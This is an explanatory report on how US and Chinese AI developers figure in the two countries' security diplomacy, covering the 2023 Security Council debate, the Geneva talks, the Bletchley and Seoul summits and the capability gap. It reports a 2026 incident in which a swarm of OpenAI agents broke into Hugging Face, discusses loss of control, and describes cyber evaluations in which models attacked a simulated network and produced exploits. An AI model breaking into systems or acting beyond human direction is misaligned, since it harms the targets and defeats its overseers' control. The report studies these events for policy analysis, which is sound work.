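# US and Chinese AI developers in the two countries' security diplomacy since 2023

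## Who the developers are and what the two governments want from them

AI security diplomacy consists of talks between states, or between people close to them, about dangers from artificial intelligence to national or international security. It took shape in 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI and the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Unlike the missiles and warheads discussed in arms negotiations, which governments hold, the most capable AI systems belong to companies, nearly all American or Chinese. These companies have taken part in the diplomacy alongside the states. Their executives have spoken at the Security Council, signed commitments at summits, met foreign experts in private and lobbied at home.

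US and Chinese AI companies may join or avoid talks about the dangers of their own products for different reasons. A company may send its chief executive to a summit because its researchers fear what they are building. It may also want to help write the rules, or its government may expect it to go. A company that stays away may see less danger, or may lack permission to discuss the subject abroad. Attending requires little sacrifice, so attendance alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Conduct that goes against a company's commercial interests, such as holding back a model it could sell or admitting to an accident, is better evidence.

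### The developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The three leading developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to the public and charges businesses by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Its strongest public model of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so customers send requests to the company's computers and never hold the models themselves. But in August 2025 it published a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, which appears in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

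Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and earns money in the same two ways. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that coding and agent work (tasks a model carries out over many steps with little supervision) had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. The company sells one underlying model in two forms. Any paying subscriber can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

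Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so it depends less on selling models. DeepMind's leading Gemini models are also closed. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI train frontier models as well.

The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. All four have published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They charge for access to models on their own servers, usually much less than the American firms do, but a customer with enough computing power can run the published models without paying them.

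DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Its R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025 because it came close to American models at a lower cost. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 ranked third in the world for a few weeks but had slipped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

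Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has the best-documented finances of the four. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025, having doubled every year since 2022. These figures come from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Anthropic's annualised revenue is about 600 times as large, though that figure is from mid-2026. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing group, can fund its Qwen models from its other businesses. It publishes the weights of some Qwen models and has offered others, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service.

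### The capability gap in late 2026

American models lead, and the lead grew during the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. At the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Moonshot had not published the weights of K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in October. The best two models that anyone could download at that point, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, each scored 32.

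Researchers often express the gap between Chinese and American models in time, because points on an index are hard to picture. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity performance that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That is close to the average on Epoch AI's broader measure, by which Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.

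Other measures of the gap have given very different results. In spring 2026, Stanford University's AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Around the same time, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, still put the gap at around 3%.

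The measured gap between US and Chinese models depends on the tests used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar scores, 91.4 and 95.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, the same two models scored 41.7 and 78.0. When most models can answer most of the questions, a large difference in ability shrinks to a few points. In October, after Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests with harder or private ones, the gap between the top model and the best Chinese one was 12 points, compared with 3 on the old version. The harder tests are the better guide, and on those China is some months behind, but officials in either country can still cite credible scores that support a different conclusion.

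### Why the talks need the companies

Before a government can negotiate over what a model can do, it has to know what the model can do, and for a closed model it needs the developer's help to find out. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with its American rivals, it measured the American models' abilities on versions that ordinary customers cannot get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Its staff tested the Chinese models without such help by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and running them on CAISI's own servers. Chinese officials can examine any open-weight model in the same way, but the strongest American models are closed. Short of espionage, Beijing has to rely on what the American companies publish and what their customers can see.

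Even Washington relies largely on developers' voluntary cooperation. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. The White House's framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models is voluntary and reportedly excludes open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

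The developers also decide who may use a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI restricts its model GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it has approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic similarly requires users to apply for access to Mythos. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this control, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves and nobody can recall the copies. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" where the model is highly capable in cyberattack. In a negotiation, a promise from Moonshot or Z.ai to restrict access can apply only to models it has not yet released.

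Governments may also depend on developers to tell them about accidents. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In that case, an outside victim could raise the alarm. If a model slips its restrictions inside a developer's own data centre, there may be no outside victim, and officials will probably hear of it only if the company tells them. In September 2026 the US and China agreed on a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but neither government can use it to report an incident its companies have kept from it. The Straits Times listed private-sector involvement among the things the plan still lacked.

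### What Washington and Beijing want

The US government wants to keep its lead in AI. America's AI Action Plan, President Trump's 2025 policy programme, directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST counts CAISI's work among its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Export controls, which ban or require licences for sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines abroad, also serve to hold China back, though the administration has relaxed some of them.

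It is less clear how large a lead would be enough. Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington who favoured tighter measures against China, and none had a definite answer. Qian concluded from the policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". This complicates diplomacy, because a government with no target can never say it has reached one and is ready to bargain. News of Chinese progress also discourages restraint at home. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the US could not risk slowing its developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

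The Trump administration also opposes global AI rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by August 2026 the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose a side and stay out of Beijing's AI framework.

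Beijing wants to catch up with the US. The Straits Times noted that it says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up. Chip restrictions hurt it most. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but Qian argues that this helps little while advanced chips and memory remain scarce. The shortage may already have delayed releases. Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its schedule because it lacked advanced chips, and added that DeepSeek was moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

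China's preferred forum is the United Nations. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government backed talks on an international AI body within the UN framework and objected to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, a plain reference to export controls. The UN is a favorable place to raise these objections because most members have no frontier developer of their own, and many share China's complaint about being shut out of advanced technology.

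These aims shape what each government asks of its companies. Washington wants its developers to stay ahead, cooperate with government testers and guard against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Beijing needs its developers to close the gap using fewer chips. These demands give companies little reason to disclose their models' weaknesses to the other country.

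### Official and unofficial talks

Official talks, which diplomats call track one, are meetings between people who speak for their states. One example is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's meeting with China's economic chief He Lifeng in New York in September 2026. Companies have no seat of their own at such meetings. The rules are looser at the Security Council and at summits, where governments often invite executives to speak, but only states make decisions.

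Unofficial talks, known as track two, bring together scientists, company staff and former officials. Diplomats call them track 1.5 when serving officials join in a private capacity. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on military AI since 2019. Participants can work through a technical problem, such as what would count as a serious incident, without conceding anything on behalf of a state, but their agreements bind no one. Outsiders also find it hard to learn who attended and what they discussed. The label "unofficial" means less on the Chinese side, where the leading universities are state institutions.

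### The dangers under discussion

Four dangers come up repeatedly in these talks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI in nuclear and military decisions.

Governments have the most evidence on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot's model attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is stronger evidence about attacks on small, badly protected firms than on banks or power grids. Attacks are also getting cheaper. *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch AI researchers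 got GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

The fear about biological weapons is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result therefore suggests weaker safeguards at Z.ai but does not show how much the model would actually help an attacker.

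Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. The break-in at Hugging Face gave diplomats a small example of agents acting on their own, though people stopped it. Governments rely on developers more for this danger than for the other three, because the first signs are likely to appear in a company's own tests.

The two governments depend less on the developers for nuclear and military decisions, because the armed forces decide where AI systems are used. The worry is that a faulty system could raise a false alarm or push commanders to act before they can check the facts. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that agreed contacts and emergency procedures could help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun thinks the two sides need only admit to shared vulnerabilities for this, and do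 not have to trust each other first.

Beijing has another worry that is not on the common list. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in an article that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political and ideological security, for instance by spreading rumours with faked audio and video, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). Chen also named Claude and GPT as models that make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. American negotiators can discuss software weaknesses, but it is hard to imagine them treating the Chinese state's ideological security as a common cause.

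## 2023: the first Security Council debate, private talks in Geneva and the Bletchley summit

Between July and November 2023, governments held their first high-level meetings on the dangers of advanced AI. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and few officials had much experience judging what such models could do. Staff from American companies took part in most of the meetings, but Chinese companies came to only one. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese officials objected to the restrictions in the same forums where they discussed safety.

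### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023 and made a debate on AI one of its main events, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting on 18 July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke as outside experts after the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, but no one spoke for a Chinese company.

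Clark told the Council that the world could not leave AI development solely to private companies, according to the verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2023). One reason he gave was that a system that helps people understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon. Another was that developers do not understand their own systems, and he compared them to people building engines without knowing the science of combustion. He also asked diplomats to think of AI as labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer, which would give a few firms great political influence.

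Clark mainly asked governments to invest in reliable tests of AI models. No standards existed for checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so companies knew far more than the governments dealing with them. He warned that without this investment, companies might end up controlling the rules meant to restrain them. He welcomed China's new rules on generative AI, along with American and European policies, as signs that governments were taking testing seriously.

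Lederer's Associated Press report on the speech, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, opened with Clark's warning that the leading companies could not guarantee the safety of their systems. Executives rarely tell governments this about their own industry. But the remedy Clark proposed would have placed little burden on Anthropic. He did not ask for a limit on the models companies could train or for a licence to sell them, and he cautioned against "grand policy ideas" without measurements to support them. Anthropic also presented itself as the safety-minded developer, so the speech suited its business as well as its stated beliefs. Britain and the US later set up government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, which do much of what Clark described.

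Zeng, who was speaking for himself and not for the Chinese government, gave a stronger warning than Clark. He told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, because people had found no way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He also thought that the systems of 2023 had no real understanding, so people should not trust them to make decisions. He wanted humans to keep control of all weapons that use AI and to have the final say over nuclear weapons, and he opposed using AI to conduct negotiations between countries. He suggested that the Council set up a working group of experts on AI, and he wanted the UN to play the central role in governing the technology. The speech is good evidence that some senior Chinese scientists already worried about losing control of AI.

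China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, expressed a milder form of the same worry. He wanted to prevent AI from running away "like a wild horse", in the UN's translation, though the wording in Reuters' *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* became better known. Zhang said people must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. He also wanted leading technology companies to make clear who was responsible for their systems and to avoid developing technologies that might do serious harm. Most of these companies were American, so his demands would have applied mainly to US firms.

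Zhang then accused "certain developed countries" of building exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others, according to the UN record. South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* translated the phrase in the singular, which points more clearly to the US. Zhang did not mention chips, but the US had imposed its chip restrictions nine months earlier. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the speech but omits the accusation.

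The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, told the Council that no state should use AI to censor or repress people, though he didn't name China either. Both governments were repeating complaints they already had about each other. DeLaurentis also asked other countries to endorse a proposed US declaration on military AI, under which armed forces would keep their systems accountable to a human chain of command.

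Other speakers disagreed about where talks on AI should take place. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. He also said that few other strategic technologies had depended so much on private companies. Brazil's ambassador began with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, then argued that the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, suited the subject better than the 15-member Council. The meeting was a briefing, so the members did not vote.

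### The private talks in Geneva

Anthropic was also talking to Chinese experts in private that month. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that American and Canadian AI companies had met Chinese scientists and policy experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The newspaper relied on people who knew about the talks, most of them unnamed. Other outlets repeated its story, so the many published accounts rely on one report.

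The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said it had seen a chance to bring together important American and Chinese figures in AI and draw attention to the risks and opportunities of models used around the world. His remarks appear in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen 2024), an article for a conservative American news service.

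Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) gives one of the fuller accounts of who attended the talks. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere sent scientists and policy staff. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions that Firstpost does not name. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet companies Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks but did not attend.

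It is unclear whether the Chinese companies declined or were never invited. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic could change how they tested their own models, whereas Tsinghua's experts could take ideas back to officials but couldn't make promises on behalf of ByteDance or Baidu. Tsinghua was closer to the industry than it appears from the guest list, though, because its researchers had founded Zhipu AI, now Z.ai.

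According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, an unnamed negotiator said that the organisers briefed officials from the White House, Britain and China before the talks. Firstpost writes that the talks had these governments' support, while Cohen reports only that the White House was aware of the planning. All three retell the same story, so the safer conclusion is that the governments knew about the talks and did not stop them. China's embassy in London told the Financial Times that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance, a general position rather than an endorsement of these meetings.

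The participants discussed the risks of more powerful AI, including misinformation and threats to social cohesion, as well as ways to encourage investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. One participant argued that nobody could set international standards for safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) unless this group agreed, and that other countries would follow more easily if it did. The participants planned further meetings on how to make AI systems respect each society's laws and values. That would have been a delicate subject, since Chinese law includes the kind of speech controls DeLaurentis had criticised at the Security Council.

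OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment on their participation. None of the accounts includes a joint text, so it is hard to say what the talks changed. The accounts also differ on how the talks related to the public meetings. Firstpost writes that the Geneva talks contributed to the discussions at the UN and at Britain's AI summit in November. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* seems to describe the opposite influence, reporting that the Geneva participants discussed proposals from those two events.

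### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's first full statement of how it wanted the world to govern AI. He announced it at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The US had tightened its chip export rules the day before, but China had probably prepared the initiative well in advance, so it is unlikely to have been a response.

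The safety proposals in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, had much in common with Western ones. The Initiative called for testing AI systems according to how risky they are and for keeping AI under human control at all times. It asked developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and major powers to be cautious about military uses. It also called on countries to work together to prevent terrorists and criminal groups from misusing the technology. Three months earlier, Clark had asked the Security Council for better testing, and American officials would have found little to dispute in these proposals.

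They would have found more to dispute in the rest. China wanted all countries to have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their political system. It opposed exclusive groups that kept others from doing so, which turned Zhang's complaint at the Security Council into formal policy. Countries that supplied AI products abroad would have to respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws. China also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's social system. A government that censors its own internet could use these principles to demand that foreign chatbots censor their answers.

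The initiative created no enforceable duties. It invited companies to help govern AI, alongside governments, research institutes and individuals, but gave them no special role. It also called for AI technologies to be released on open-source terms. Chinese developers later became the main publishers of powerful open-weight models, but this call is weak evidence that Beijing told them to do so. They also had commercial reasons, such as winning foreign users who might not trust a service hosted in China.

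China's ambassador forwarded the text of the initiative to Guterres five days after the announcement, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Chinese officials therefore had a published position of their own before they travelled to a summit that Britain had designed.

### The Bletchley summit

In June, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and President Biden agreed on Britain's plan for a summit on AI risks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

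Sunak's decision to invite China was controversial because Western relations with Beijing were tense. Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, supported the invitation, arguing that safety talks without China would be meaningless. Less than a week before the summit, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted. But he said the government would have to wait and see whether Chinese officials came, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

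Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit, led by Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology. Alibaba and Tencent also attended, the only Chinese firms among the 40 companies and industry bodies on the official guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The guest list also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, but not Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Moonshot and DeepSeek were only a few months old.

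Tencent attended the Bletchley summit but had not taken part in the Geneva talks, whose second round was held only weeks earlier. A Chinese company may find it easier to discuss AI safety abroad when its own government is present, or Tencent may not have been invited to Geneva. In either case, attending a large summit committed it to very little.

On the first day, Wu shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department ran the chip export controls. Raimondo said that countries had to look for global solutions even as they competed. Wu called for cooperation to reduce unintended harm from frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the summit.

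The US and China, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also recognised that developers might fail to keep AI systems in line with human intentions, a problem close to what the field now calls loss of control. They agreed to support an international network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024.

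The declaration gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. The governments encouraged but did not require companies to be open about how they measured and reduced dangerous abilities. Each country could also regulate according to its national circumstances.

This loose wording helps explain why Washington and Beijing could both accept the declaration, as does the absence of anything on military AI, nuclear weapons or chips, the subjects on which they were most likely to clash. Even so, the declaration put China on record, in the same document as the US, as accepting that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Though vague, it was of some use to diplomats, who had no earlier shared text to build on.

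The second day produced a more practical agreement, which did not include China. Ten countries, including Britain and the US, joined the European Union and ten companies in backing a plan to test new models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies. None of the ten was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list. Sunak said "like-minded governments and AI companies" would work together on tests before a model's release, according to a Reuters report carried by WTAQ, an American radio station.

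Under this plan, governments would ensure that outsiders tested frontier models, so that companies were no longer the only judges of their own products. The UK government also said it aimed to share test results with other countries where relevant and to develop common standards over time. The testing plan came closer than anything else governments agreed in 2023 to what Clark had asked for at the Security Council.

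There was an obvious reason to leave China out of pre-release testing, since American companies would hardly have wanted Chinese officials to see products they had not yet shown competitors. But the plan also gave Western testers no access to unreleased Chinese models, so the two largest AI powers still had no shared way to check each other's systems. Zhang had complained of exclusive clubs in July, and Chinese officials could now cite the testing plan as another example.

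Reports conflicted on whether China attended the second day. Reuters first reported that Chinese representatives were not included. China then said it had attended a high-level ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters (2023), while a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* also says that Wu attended the closed government meetings, though this was not publicly acknowledged at the time. Wu therefore probably took part in some of the private discussions but not in the testing agreement. When a journalist asked why Britain had excluded China from the final day, Sunak did not answer directly. He said some people had opposed inviting China and others had predicted that it would never reach an agreement, and that both groups were wrong.

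### The Biden-Xi meeting and the companies' influence

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the summit. They promised official talks on the risks of advanced AI, and these began in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) calls the Woodside discussion the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. It reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up a channel between the capitals for AI emergencies.

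That account dates from May 2026, when the two governments were again considering such a channel, and hindsight may have made the 2023 promise sound more like an emergency hotline than it was. The leaders had publicly agreed only to talks between officials, with no set result.

Company staff had already met Chinese experts in the summer and autumn before the promise. Those meetings may have helped governments start talking, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. When news of the Geneva talks broke in January 2024, Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, asked in *Subbing in industry* (2024) whether companies and experts might achieve what governments could not.

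The dates suggest that governments moved before companies did. China hosted an informal Security Council meeting on emerging technologies, including AI, in 2021. In February 2023 it published a paper offering to talk to other countries about AI security, and by the middle of that year the US had proposed its declaration on military AI. Sunak and Biden agreed on the AI summit in June, before the first Geneva meeting. Britain sent Guterres its plan for the Security Council debate on 14 July. Published accounts date the first Geneva meeting only to July, so it may have taken place after the debate. Even if the Geneva meeting came first, Britain would have needed more than a few days to arrange a debate at that level, and Clark spoke at the debate because a government gave him the chance.

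Unofficial talks did help prepare one part of the Woodside meeting. China had cut off military talks with the US after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart them. According to Sarah Beran, who was then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, American officials used unofficial meetings to suggest how the talks might resume and then negotiated the matter through formal channels. Her account, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), concerns military contacts, not advanced AI or the companies that build it.

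Scholars and former officers had also been discussing AI with Chinese counterparts since about 2019, before OpenAI and Anthropic went to Geneva in 2023, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with a participant. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told KPBS that years of such quiet talks made it possible for the US and Chinese presidents to agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

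The companies may still have influenced what governments said once the meetings began. OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in both the October talks in Geneva and the Bletchley summit shortly afterwards. But people outside the Geneva talks do not have the proposals made there, so they cannot compare them with the Bletchley declaration. The companies' role in the testing plan is much clearer, because governments could not test unreleased models unless developers provided them. Joining that plan, which did not include China, was therefore the most concrete contribution American developers made to AI diplomacy in 2023.

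## 2024: company safety commitments and the first official talks

The official talks that Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the two governments never held a second round under Biden. A week after the Geneva talks, 16 developers, one of them Chinese, signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In December, 17 Chinese companies signed their own set of safety commitments.

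### The Geneva talks

Only officials took part in the Geneva talks. Two technology specialists led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Commerce Department officials joined them, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

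American officials expected no "deliverables" from the Geneva talks, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported that one official said the two countries were competing to shape the rules on AI but might find some that all countries could accept. It also reported that the Biden administration was planning measures to keep China and Russia away from the most advanced American models.

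The two sides wanted to discuss different things. The newsletter Geopolitechs wrote that the Americans worried about catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and wondered whether China would control them as strictly as the US. American companies also feared falling behind if Washington tightened its rules and Beijing did not. Most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and about how far US export controls would go. Some thought China already regulated AI better than the US did.

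The two governments published separate summaries instead of a joint statement. The Americans described the discussion as "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it in-depth, professional and constructive. In their summary, the Americans stressed that AI had to be safe, secure and trustworthy before countries could enjoy its benefits. In theirs, which Geopolitechs translated in full, the Chinese asked for the UN to take the leading role in governing AI.

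Each government also recorded a complaint. The US said it had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but PBS noted in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* that the US spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse. China said it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. Neither readout mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or gave a date for another meeting. The only recorded points of agreement, both from the Chinese readout, were that AI brings opportunities as well as risks and that officials should carry out what their presidents had agreed.

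### Why no second round followed

In August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to China Daily. The two governments had not held it by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

Center blames Beijing, saying in WVIA's interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Americans had taken the presidents' instructions seriously, while the Chinese officials were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), published the day after the talks, reported that Chinese experts blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

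Both accounts are partisan, but they are more compatible than they first appear. Chinese officials came with a grievance about chips, and nothing in the American readout suggests that the US offered to relax its rules. A dialogue about safety alone gave Beijing little that it wanted. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that AI talks could not be fully separated from the rest of the US-China relationship.

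Taiwan is a less convincing explanation. In July China suspended arms control consultations with the US, citing American arms sales to the island, though Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, suggested that disappointment with earlier talks may also have contributed. Wang agreed to a second round on AI the following month, so the suspension evidently did not cover AI. The American election in November probably mattered more. A government that expected little from the talks had no reason to hurry before it knew who the next president would be.

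### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the opening day they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The American signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Others came from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory.

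The main promise in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was that each company would set a threshold at which a severe risk from one of its models became "intolerable" unless the company acted to reduce it. The company would explain how it had chosen this threshold and give specific examples. It would then assess its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and monitor how close they were to the threshold.

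A company whose model reached the threshold could continue developing or releasing it only if safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below that threshold. If no safeguard was good enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. For example, a company might decide that its models must never help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. If tests showed that a new model could do so, the company might train it to refuse such requests. If testers could still get the information and no other safeguard worked, the company would have to hold the model back.

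This promise could oblige a company to give up a product it had already paid to build. But each company chose its own threshold, judged whether it had crossed it, and could later change its approach if it publicly explained why. The signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the commitments gave no outside body the power to enforce them.

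The signatories also agreed to take advice on their thresholds from "home governments as appropriate" and to share with them details that were too sensitive to publish. That meant the Chinese government for Zhipu and the US government for OpenAI. The arrangement therefore gave neither government any information about tests by the other country's companies beyond what those companies made public.

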